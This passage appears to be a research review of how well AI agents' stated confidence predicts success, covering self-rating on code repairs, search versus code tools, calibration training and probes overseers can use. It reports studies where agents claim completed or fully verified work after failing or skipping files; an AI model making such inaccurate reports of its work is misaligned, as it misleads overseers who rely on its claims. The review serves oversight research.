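### Agents that rate themselves as they work

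In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked agents to estimate their own success. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on 499 repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the problem, and after submitting, it estimated the chance that it had succeeded. The instructions stressed that the test measured the accuracy of these estimates rather than success at the repairs.

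All ten models were overconfident. Only GPT-4o, the weakest at the task, became substantially less overconfident as it worked, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve. It then dropped below its starting value as their confidence on the other tasks slowly caught up. Several of them recovered much of the lost AUROC when they reviewed the submitted work. Reasoning models did no better than the rest.

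For four of the ten models, estimates made after submission had a significantly higher AUROC than estimates made after the first tool call. This result comes from five times as many tasks as Kaddour and colleagues used, and it is a further reason to doubt that early estimates are generally better.

Confidence also changed in different directions, rising in the Sonnet models and falling in Claude Opus 4.5. The models and benchmarks differed, but so did the position of the judge. Barkan and colleagues' agents judged their own work partway through, whereas a separate instance, which was asked about signs of confusion, judged Opus 4.5's attempt from outside. An unfinished repair may look worse to a reader than to the agent that is carrying out a plan. No experiment has yet had the same model judge the same attempt from both positions.

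### Can experience of failure correct the estimates?

Barkan and colleagues also asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python problems, without tools and with reasoning switched off. They warned in the prompt that a wrong prediction could lead to "a very costly mistake". Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, though most ranked the problems better than chance. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but showed no trend in the Llama and GPT families.

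In a further experiment, the model received nine such problems in a row as work contracts. It could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 for a correct solution and losing $1 for a wrong one. With a probability $p$ of success, the expected profit is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

so a contract is worth accepting when $p$ exceeds 50%. The researchers chose the problems so that each model could solve half of them, and told the model the result after every contract it accepted.

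All the models still predicted more than 50% success at the ninth contract. Some made better decisions anyway. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 changed almost nothing and roughly broke even. The models' choices closely followed their stated confidence, with each model accepting contracts above some threshold and declining those below it. The thresholds were risk-averse, which partly offset the inflated estimates. That caution doesn't help an overseer who reads a model's stated confidence as a probability.

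### Tests on newer agents

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better discrimination than Kaddour and colleagues found. Five open models, including Kimi K2.6, searched the web to answer difficult research questions and stated their confidence at every step. The AUROC averaged 0.85 at the last step. Halfway through, it was at most 0.60, and token confidence did no better.

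The researchers attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, agents changed approach at least once in 87% of attempts, and 8.5 times per attempt on average. Confidence in an approach the agent later drops is a poor predictor of whether the final answer is correct. Agents changed direction less on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where earlier actions are harder to undo. Halfway through those tasks, AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested.

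AUROC at the end of those command-line tasks was 0.79 to 0.87, so the difference between web research and programming does not fully explain Kaddour and colleagues' lower range of 0.51 to 0.58. Part of the gap is probably due to access, since these agents had run commands and seen the output, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers had read-only access. The mix of tasks may also contribute, because an agent can score well by recognising which questions are hard. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) studied a small model trained to predict its own success. The model learned to recognise tasks it would fail but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

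Li and colleagues' agents gave confidence estimates that ranked well but were poorly calibrated. Halfway through their research, the agents stated an average confidence of 77% but succeeded 31% of the time. At the end they stated 65%, and the ECE was still 0.34. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence was useful for ranking but too high to read as a probability.

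*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It gave 100 simulated household tasks to eight models and made some actions fail without an error message, for example by having the agent drop what it was holding. At each stage the model listed which requirements it had met or would meet, and stated its confidence that the list was exactly right.

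Before starting, the models generally expected near-complete success. They lowered this estimate as they worked, and their lists were more accurate at the end than at the start in all eight cases, but they still overestimated what they had finished. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the final lists ranged from 0.09 to 0.35. Much of the error came from misread steps. One agent, told to wash its face and then eat bread, ate an eggplant and reported progress with 96% confidence. Such false reports of progress also raised the models' confidence that they would finish the task.

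For the final lists, AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right lists from wrong ones, was between 0.69 and 0.86. These figures are not comparable with those for software repairs, because a model can be rightly confident that it has failed. AUROC was higher after the work than before it for five of the eight models and lower for the other three.

Other recent tests record what agents claim at the end without asking for a probability. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that an agent running Kimi K3 had failed. The agent wrote a final report for 35 of them, and each time it claimed that all the requirements had been verified. In *RUIBench*, a 2026 test of agents that control robots, Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed attempts by claiming it had completed the task, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its failed attempts, often when the failure was visible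 to the camera.

Agents also make false claims about their work when the outcome is not hidden from them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and checked which files they had opened, information that was also in the agents' own records. The agent skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs its report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files. Claude Fable 5 made an explicit false claim in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs. However, the same agents might have expressed less confidence if asked for a probability, so their false claims can't be treated as stated probabilities.

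*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) varied whether success was visible. A separate judge wrongly approved unproductive rounds of work at a rate of 0.44 when success depended on a hidden measure, but never did so when it could check the product against a specification. When the agent judged its own work, its error rate was 0.50 even with the specification in view, because it accepted every claim without checking.

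### Hard tasks or the agentic format?

The hard-easy effect alone could produce gaps as large as the ones Kaddour and colleagues measured. The simplest explanation of the effect, according to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, is regression to the mean: confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it varies less than accuracy does. Suppose a model states 85% confidence on questions it gets right 85% of the time, and its confidence falls by 3 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. It would then state about 68% on tasks it solves 27% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% of its repair tasks, and its reviewers stated 61%.

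Self-ratings on ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled version, show the same pattern within agentic work. According to the LessWrong post *your agents are not time aware*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed 65% and 61% of the tests on average and overrated their scores by about 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 82% and still overrated itself. Claude Opus 5 passed 97% and usually rated itself more than 10 points too low, so the agentic format doesn't always push estimates upwards. However, on one program where the two newer models scored 7% and 14.5%, both guessed around 70%. The evidence is imperfect because the models predicted scores rather than probabilities and because, as a commenter pointed out, the newer models rated themselves in a separate turn while the older ones did so in the same turn as the task.

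Two other results suggest the same thing. Barkan and colleagues found that models were already overconfident on short Python problems, without tools or intermediate steps. In *Beyond Confidence*, the models' confidence ratings were almost always too optimistic on ordinary test questions.

But difficulty can't explain everything, because in Kaddour and colleagues' data the tasks and outcomes stay the same at every stage while the estimates change. Claude's average estimate was 64% before the work, 17% three quarters of the way through and 61% after it. GPT's average varied by 26 points across the stages and Gemini's by 37. These shifts, which came from changes in what the estimator saw and what the prompt asked for, were about as large as the overconfidence itself. Some of the changes affected information as well as format, so a perfect estimator's numbers for individual tasks would vary too,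 but its average over all 100 tasks should have stayed near the true success rate at every stage.

Agents probably mispredict their own success partly because they are uncertain about the task itself. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents overestimated their own scores on long, specialised tasks on average, but the error shrank when they received more information about the task.

These results don't show how much each cause contributes, because none of them compares agentic tasks with single questions at equal accuracy. The closest comparisons add tools to question answering. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that search tools increased overconfidence while code tools reduced it, which suggests that "agentic" is too broad a category.

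## Do search and code tools make a model's confidence more reliable?

A search engine gives an agent other people's statements, while a code interpreter runs the agent's own code and returns a result or an error. *The Confidence Dichotomy* tested whether the two kinds of tool affect confidence differently in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024.

The model answered questions in three set-ups: without tools, with a prompt offering it a tool, and after training with reinforcement learning to use the tool. The tool was a search engine for two sets of factual questions, NQ and HotpotQA, and a Python interpreter for three sets of mathematics problems.

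### Confidence in wrong answers

The researchers measured overconfidence as the model's average stated confidence on wrong answers. They used only the set $\mathcal{D}$ of questions that the model got wrong in all three set-ups, so that each comparison covered the same questions:

$$\mathrm{MCIP} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{D}}\hat{p}_i$$

$\hat{p}_i$ is the stated confidence on question $i$, and a lower MCIP is better. Each table cell gives the share of all answers that were right, then the MCIP.

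| Questions | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (search) | 15.5% / 0.879 | 34.3% / 0.901 | 43.1% / 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 18.7% / 0.859 | 22.4% / 0.911 | 27.4% / 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 12.2% / 0.968 | 4.4% / 0.915 | 18.2% / 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 15.7% / 0.968 | 5.8% / 0.904 | 19.8% / 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 63.4% / 0.971 | 48.6% / 0.913 | 77.0% / 0.890 |

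Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. The researchers attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, which clearly signals a problem. A search nearly always returns results, and these often share words with the question even when they don't answer it. The model may then become more confident simply because it has searched. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured only the change in confidence.

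### Could the questions explain the contrast?

The questions stay the same within a row, so their difficulty cannot explain the change there. Difficulty could still explain the contrast between the tools, because the researchers never tested both tools on the same questions.

The model's confidence in its wrong answers also differed without tools: it was about 0.97 in mathematics and 0.86 to 0.88 on factual questions. Confidence in mathematics could hardly rise, so any large change had to be a decrease. But this ceiling can't explain why confidence on factual questions rose to almost 0.97 with search.

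Poor tool use could explain part of the fall in confidence in mathematics. When the researchers only prompted the model to use code, it solved fewer problems than without code, so it may have become less confident because its programs kept failing. After training, it solved more problems than without code, yet its confidence in wrong answers was even lower, so poor tool use is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the researchers used a different training method for each tool, and training can change how a model states confidence regardless of the tool. For this model, the evidence supports both the increase with search and the decrease with code well, but an experiment would have to offer both tools on the same questions to show that the type of tool causes the difference.

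MCIP also leaves out correct answers, so it can rise while overall calibration improves. Suppose the model's average confidence on all NQ questions equalled its MCIP. The gap between confidence and accuracy would then fall from 0.72 without search to 0.52 with trained search, because accuracy rose much more than confidence did. The 0.52 gap is close to the expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.528 that the researchers measured for the trained agent. On HotpotQA, the same calculation gives almost no change, from 0.67 to 0.69.

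Code did not make the model well calibrated either. The trained code agent had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.692 on AIME 2024, about the same as the trained search agent's 0.699 on HotpotQA.

### Training agents to state better confidence

The researchers next rewarded agents for accurate confidence as well as right answers. RLCR, the method that Wang and colleagues also studied, gives any answer stated at 0% confidence a reward of 0, whether it is right or wrong, so an agent can avoid penalties by giving poor answers with no confidence. When the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter search agent this way, its ECE on NQ fell to 0.091, but its accuracy also fell, from 43.1% to 22.3%.

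Their alternative, the Margin-Separated Calibration Reward (MSCR), keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers apart. With $c$ for stated confidence, it is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1+\beta_1\bigl(1-(1-c)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -\beta_2c^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

A right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are equal, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right. The table compares search agents trained only to answer correctly with agents trained using MSCR. SimpleQA Verified is a set of factual questions that the researchers did not use in training.

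| Model | NQ, answers right | NQ, ECE | NQ, AUROC | SimpleQA Verified, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43.1% → 45.5% | 0.528 → 0.303 | 0.600 → 0.699 | 0.610 → 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.1% → 69.3% | 0.363 → 0.238 | 0.563 → 0.637 | 0.441 → 0.150 |
| Qwen3 4B | 45.7% → 45.5% | 0.452 → 0.272 | 0.634 → 0.724 | 0.287 → 0.106 |

The training also reduced the code agent's ECE, from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500 and, by a smaller proportion, from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024.

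For two of the three search models, the ECE and Brier score after MSCR training were almost identical on every question set. The two scores nearly match when a model always states a confidence near 0% or 100%, so these models had probably learned to accept or reject their answers rather than to estimate probabilities.

*DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) retested MSCR with Qwen2.5 7B on eight sets of factual questions and found a smaller benefit. ECE fell from 0.518 to 0.300 and AUROC rose from 0.552 to 0.647, but accuracy fell from 37.0% to 33.5%. RLCR did better on all three measures, with an ECE of 0.188, an AUROC of 0.682 and an accuracy of 36.7%, so RLCR's loss of accuracy in the earlier study was not inevitable.

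Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in their test, at 0.151, but its AUROC was only 0.538, and its Brier score of 0.249 was about what a constant confidence of 50% would get. Only training improved the ranking of answers. Temperature scaling had done poorly in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, which fixed the temperature at 1.5.

Xu and colleagues also asked agents for their confidence twice, once after the last search and again after the answer. The earlier rating had a lower ECE in all four models they compared, though the later one sometimes had a slightly higher AUROC. Changing the model's activation at the earlier rating moved the final confidence about five times as much as changing it at the end of the answer. The agent therefore seems either to set its confidence after reading the evidence or to repeat the number it already gave, rather than reassess the finished answer.

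### The same questions with search on and off

*Look It Up* tests larger commercial models. In its August 2026 version, four models answered 783 questions about facts from before their training ended, first with search disabled and then with up to two searches allowed. The prompt did not encourage them to search.

| Model | Answers right, search off → on | ECE, off → on | Brier score, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
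| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% → 84.6% | 0.10 → 0.27 | 0.11 → 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% → 74.7% | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% → 90.7% | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.15 → 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% → 86.8% | 0.08 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.41 |

With search on, every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. The paper concludes that search made the models overconfident, but overconfidence alone can't produce these figures. Sonnet 4.6 got 13.2% of the questions wrong with search on. Even if it had stated 100% confidence every time, its ECE and Brier score would both have been 0.13, not 0.21 and 0.41. Scores that high require low confidence in many of its right answers too. The other three models' scores are also too high for overconfidence alone to explain. Either search lowered the models' confidence in right answers, which contradicts the paper's explanation, or the calculation contains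 an error. The paper is therefore weak evidence that search inflates confidence, and its figures are not a reliable measure of the size of the effect.

The confidence scores from its two prompts were closely correlated, about as closely with search as without. But one wording could still have produced higher confidence throughout, because a correlation doesn't measure differences in average level.

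### Do models search when they are unsure?

The two smaller models were fairly good at choosing when to search. GPT-5-mini searched on 607 of the 783 questions. It had answered only 40% of those correctly with search off, compared with 94% of the 176 questions where it chose not to search. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 36% and 79%. This pattern would be expected if low confidence triggered searches, but it doesn't show that the models chose when to search using the same assessment that produced their stated confidence. The corresponding counts for the two larger models contradict their overall accuracy, so they can't be used to judge how well those models chose when to search.

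By searching, GPT-5-mini corrected 246 wrong answers, made 26 right ones wrong and left 117 wrong. All four models were less accurate after two searches than after one, but this doesn't show that the second search lowered accuracy, because models probably search again when a question is hard.

The models sometimes failed to search when they needed to. On 288 questions whose answers had changed since their training, they searched between 87.5% and 93.9% of the time, and every answer they gave without searching was wrong.

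Recalibration can make a model's stated confidence more useful for deciding whether to search. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), isotonic recalibration cut the expected calibration error of this confidence from 0.618 to 0.029 on a set of factual questions before the agent used it to make that decision. Models have also been overconfident about which tool to use. Shen, Zhu and Chen (2024) found in *SMARTCAL* that more than 90% of the confidence ratings older models gave their tool choices were in ranges where confidence exceeded accuracy.

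### BrowseComp and the quality of the search

The idea that browsing harms calibration comes from BrowseComp, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese counterpart, describes the same trend. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, whose calibration error was 59% without search and 65% with it.

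In that example, accuracy fell from 23.2% to 7.6% when the model searched. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error, so confidence also fell, but by less, from about 82% to 73%. The comparison also set a model without tools against DeepSeek's chat product, which searched only once per question. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searched repeatedly, had the highest accuracy of any system tested (42.9%) and a calibration error of only 9%.

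A cleaner experiment changes search quality while keeping the model and questions the same. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did this with 830 BrowseComp questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The weaker search engine matched keywords, and the stronger one compared meanings.

| Model | Answers right, weaker → stronger search | Calibration error, weaker → stronger search |
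|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% → 35.4% | 69.0% → 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% → 36.1% | 22.0% → 12.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% → 70.1% | 13.5% → 9.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% → 63.5% | 12.6% → 16.8% |

Better search improved the calibration of most of the models, but not of o3 or Qwen3-32B. In every case, calibration error fell by less than accuracy rose, which suggests that confidence usually rose too, but was better justified. Letting GPT-4.1 read whole documents instead of excerpts raised its accuracy by another 8 points and barely changed its calibration error, so its confidence apparently rose about as much as its accuracy.

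Newer agents still differ widely in calibration. In *K-BrowseComp*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 questions about Korea and allowed up to ten searches for each. GPT-5.4-mini, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all got 30% to 31% right, but their calibration errors were 38%, 27% and 18%. Since they did about equally well on the same questions, difficulty can't explain the gap. GPT-5.5 got 46% right and had a calibration error of 32%. The models were never tested without search, so we can't tell whether search improved their calibration.

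*BrowseConf* (2025) tested search agents and found, like Li and colleagues, that confidence was badly calibrated but still ranked answers well by how likely they were to be correct. The best model was right only 53% of the time when its stated confidence was 90% to 94%. Across models, though, accuracy was close to zero when stated confidence was below 70% and more than double the average when it was above 95%.

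### When a tool result justifies more confidence

By Bayes' rule, a tool result should change the odds that an answer is right according to how much more often that result appears with right answers than with wrong ones.

Suppose an agent is 50% sure of a false claim and finds a web page that repeats it. If many sites copy popular claims without checking them, the agent might find such a page 90% of the time for true claims and 80% of the time for false ones. With these invented figures, its confidence should rise only to 53%. Ten more pages copied from the same source should add almost nothing.

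Now suppose the agent is 50% sure that a software repair works, and runs a unit test, a small program that checks one piece of the code. If the test fails on 2% of correct repairs and 60% of faulty ones, a failure should lower the agent's confidence to about 3%. A pass should raise it to 71%, because the test would probably have exposed a faulty repair.

Retrieved text can inflate token confidence, much as repeating an answer in a conversation does. *Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026; not the earlier paper of that name on effort ratings) found that words search agents copied from retrieved documents had about 1.6 times the probability of other words. For one agent, a confidence score based on these probabilities stayed at 87% of its peak even on questions where every attempt was wrong.

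The researchers instead scored each attempt by the share of words in its final answer that appeared in a single retrieved document. This score separated right attempts from wrong ones better than the token-based score did (AUROC 0.908 versus 0.837). But it measures only whether a document supports the answer, so an answer that repeats a false claim from the document would also score well.

A tool's effect on the reliability of a model's confidence depends on how closely the tool's results track the truth, which can vary within one type of tool. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the documents that people had verified as supporting evidence, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that when researchers removed the supporting documents from the search index, MiniMax M2.5 got 8.0% right, compared with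 44.5% when it had no tools. The effect of search also varies by subject. In *TimeSeek* (2026), search helped models forecast economic and sporting events, but it often made no difference or made forecasts worse in politics and science.

Code can also give weak evidence, because a program that runs without errors may still solve the wrong equation. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that models' uncertainty often failed to identify incorrect programs, even after recalibration or repeated sampling. A passing test is weaker evidence if the agent wrote it, since the agent may have misread the task in the same way when writing the test.

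## What can an overseer do to get a confidence worth acting on?

An overseer who receives an answer or a finished piece of work can accept it, check it, or escalate it to someone with more expertise. The best choice depends on the probability $p$ that the work is right. If a check costs $K$ and always finds a fault, and accepting faulty work costs $F$, a check is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,F > K$$

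If a check costs 50 dollars and an accepted fault costs 500, the overseer should skip the check only when $p$ is above 90%. The same rule applies to escalation, which costs more and makes sense when an ordinary check would miss the fault. Inflated confidence leads the overseer to skip checks that would have been worth their cost.

### A threshold for 100 patches

Suppose an agent submits 100 code patches, 72 of them faulty, and the overseer accepts every patch that a reviewing model scores at 0.7 or higher. In Kaddour and colleagues' software tests, 72% of faulty patches reached that score under ordinary review and 45% under bug-finding review. At those rates, the overseer would accept about 52 faulty patches with ordinary review and about 32 with bug-finding review.

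These counts aren't enough to tell which review is better, because a stricter reviewer also rejects correct patches. The table adds invented figures for the correct patches.

| Review | Faulty patches accepted | Correct patches accepted | Share of accepted patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52 | 24 | 32% |
| Bug-finding, if it rejects few good patches | 32 | 20 | 38% |
| Bug-finding, if it rejects many | 32 | 12 | 27% |

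In the last row, the accepted patches are correct slightly less often than patches chosen at random, 28% of which would be correct. The stricter review could still cost less than ordinary review. It sends 20 more faulty patches and 12 more correct ones to a check, which saves $20F$ in faults and adds $32K$ in checks. Ignoring the cost of the review itself, it costs less if a fault costs more than 1.6 times as much as a check.

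If letting a fault through is ten times as bad as doing a check, the overseer should check all 100 patches, because the accepted ones are far below 90% correct in every row. Patches scored 0.7 or higher succeed less than 40% of the time here, so the overseer can't use the score in the formula without adjusting it.

### Recalibration in the format of use

To learn what a confidence score means, the overseer has to collect outcomes from the same model, prompt, tools and kind of task as in actual use. The sample should include work that the overseer would normally accept unchecked, since its faults would otherwise stay hidden. The overseer then fits a correction to the scores on some of these cases, tests it on the rest, and repeats this whenever the model or the prompt changes. Simple improvements, such as presenting the answer as the user's, also change the scores, so they have to be made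 before the correction is fitted.

Outcomes are hard to collect for agentic tasks, because each one takes a full run and a reliable verdict. If half of 20 tasks with similar confidence scores succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate extends about 22 percentage points either side of 50%. With 100 tasks, it extends about 10.

Testing a model on single questions takes much less work than testing it on agent tasks, but a correction fitted on single questions can fail for agents. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on quiz questions and gets 80% of them right, then states 90% on software repairs and completes 30%. A correction fitted on the quiz turns 90% into 80%, which is still 50 points too high for the repairs. No correction that uses only the stated confidence can fit both tasks, because it must turn 90% into the same number for each.

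Recalibration can leave many confident errors even in the format it was fitted for. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, tested temperature scaling on five sets of factual questions. It cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.357 to 0.185, but 69.4% of wrong answers still had confidence above 50%. A version that chose a temperature for each input reached an ECE of 0.166, with 53.4% of wrong answers still above 50%.

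### Reading the whole attempt

An overseer can also estimate an agent's chance of success without asking the agent. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang and colleagues do this from the trajectory, the record of everything the agent did. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), takes the probabilities of all the tokens the agent wrote and condenses them into 48 features $\mathbf{x}$. These describe how the probabilities change between steps, how much they vary within a step, what they were in the first and last steps, and how long the attempt was. A weighted sum turns the features into a confidence:

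$$c = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b)$$

The researchers fitted the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the shift $b$ on attempts with known outcomes. The formula has the same form as Platt scaling but with 48 inputs instead of one, so it can change the order of the scores as well as their level. A reduced version keeps only the most useful features.

The table compares the reduced version with simpler signals. SimpleQA contains factual questions, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and HLE contains very hard expert questions. An agent that could write and run code answered the questions in all three sets. Each cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC.

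| Signal | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.656 / 0.614 |
| Token confidence at the last step | 0.101 / 0.699 | 0.424 / 0.614 | 0.686 / 0.604 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.436 / 0.628 |
| HTC, reduced | 0.068 / 0.752 | 0.102 / 0.706 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

The improvement on HLE, which looks the most impressive, comes mostly from lowering the overall level of confidence. The agent fails most HLE questions, and HTC, like Platt scaling, can shift confidence below 50%. HTC also learned from past outcomes, whereas the stated confidence in the first row was left uncorrected. AUROC is the fairer comparison, and it improved clearly on SimpleQA and GPQA but only slightly on HLE. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the outcomes and agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time, so an ECE as low as 0.031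 is less exact than it looks.

The calculation takes almost no time. On SimpleQA, the method had lower and steadier error than neural networks when it had only 100 to 400 attempts to learn from. Its main requirement is access to token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a calibrator fitted on one set of tasks works on another. The table shows the reduced version. HotpotQA has multi-step factual questions, MMLU-Pro has hard multiple-choice questions, and GAIA has assistant tasks that need planning and tools.

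| Fitted on → tested on | ECE | ECE if fitted on the test task | AUROC | AUROC if fitted on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro → HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Seven question sets → GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

The calibrator transferred between similar factual questions. When fitted on MMLU-Pro and applied to HLE, it ranked attempts as well as one fitted on HLE, but its confidence was about 50 points off. An overseer could have relied on it to rank attempts, but would have made serious mistakes by applying a 90% threshold.

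On GAIA, calibrators fitted on only factual or only reasoning questions had an ECE of about 0.26, compared with 0.17 for a calibrator with the same features fitted on GAIA itself. Pooling all seven question sets lowered the ECE to 0.118. The researchers see this as a step towards a universal calibrator, but its Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 from a constant confidence of 50%. The pooled calibrator was therefore of little use for individual GAIA tasks.

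This is the closest evidence on whether a correction still works when the format changes, and it probably understates the difficulty. The researchers ran the question sets through an agent too, so the calibrators were tested on new tasks but not on the move from a plain prompt to an agent.

### Reading the model's activations

An overseer with access to the model itself can also use its activations, as MTCal does for disputed conversations. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested two ways of doing this on interactive coding tasks in Bash, SQL and Python, with up to ten turns each. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B.

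Latent Trajectory Dynamics measures how far the activations move between stages of the attempt, such as from reasoning to action, and summarises the movement in 28 features. The Action Representation Probe averages the final-layer activations from the end of each action in the attempt, compresses the average to 64 numbers and predicts success from them. It leaves out the final "submit" command so that it can't just learn from how the attempt ended.

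The probe had a higher AUROC than HTC in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. For the 14-billion-parameter model on SQL, the AUROC was 0.842 for the probe, 0.743 for HTC and 0.624 for average token probability. The exception was DeepSeek on Bash, where the probe reached 0.650 and HTC 0.698. Bash had only 200 tasks, so its figures are the least certain.

ECE is misleading in this comparison. For DeepSeek on Python, recalibrated token probability had an almost perfect ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.520, so it gave nearly every attempt the average success rate. The probe had a higher ECE, at 0.040, but its AUROC was 0.784, and only the probe could help an overseer choose which programs to check.

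Reading the probe takes less than 0.05 milliseconds because the model computes the activations anyway. Mammen and colleagues suggest using the probe to stop an agent before an action takes effect, but they averaged activations over whole attempts, so their results don't show how early it could identify a failure. They also fitted and tested each probe on the same kind of task and didn't compare the probes with stated confidence. An overseer will probably need to fit a new probe for each setting, given how HTC transferred and how Tran's probe deteriorated after persuasion.

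### Training a model to state a better number

Training can improve the stated number itself, which anyone can then read without special access. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, start from the probabilities $q_i$ that a model assigns to each possible percentage $i$ after its answer. With $y$ as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, they train the model to reduce

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

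If answers of some kind are right 70% of the time, the average squared-error penalty is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 for stating 90% confidence and 0.21 for stating 70%, which is the lowest possible. The method doesn't need a target confidence for each question. It used one response to each of 2,000 HotpotQA questions and took four minutes on four graphics processors.

The researchers then tested the models on four other question sets, including school arithmetic and common misconceptions, and asked for "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a percentage. The last column averages over all five sets.

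| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, four other sets | AUROC with high, medium or low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.572 → 0.651 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.552 → 0.629 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.519 → 0.664 |

The training carried over to new questions and to a new scale, though with smaller gains in ECE than on HotpotQA. Qwen improved least, possibly because of the problem that Wang and colleagues identified in RLCR. ConfTuner considers all 101 values, not just the one the model states, but the push on each value is still proportional to $q_i$, so values that the model almost never states change slowly.

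Another of the tests may be more useful to an overseer without access to the main model. The trained Llama model rated GPT-4o's answers with an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own ratings. A small open model can therefore rate a commercial model's answers with better calibration than the commercial model itself, although it ranks them only a little better. All the tests used single questions, and Li and colleagues leave more complex conversations to future work.

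### Turning repeated samples into one number

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to train a model to state in one response a confidence that would otherwise take ten samples to estimate. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of correct answers set a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for ten, and the model then trained on its most common answer together with that target.

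The planned version of the experiment failed. It kept only the questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high targets, and the model learned to state high confidence everywhere. AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

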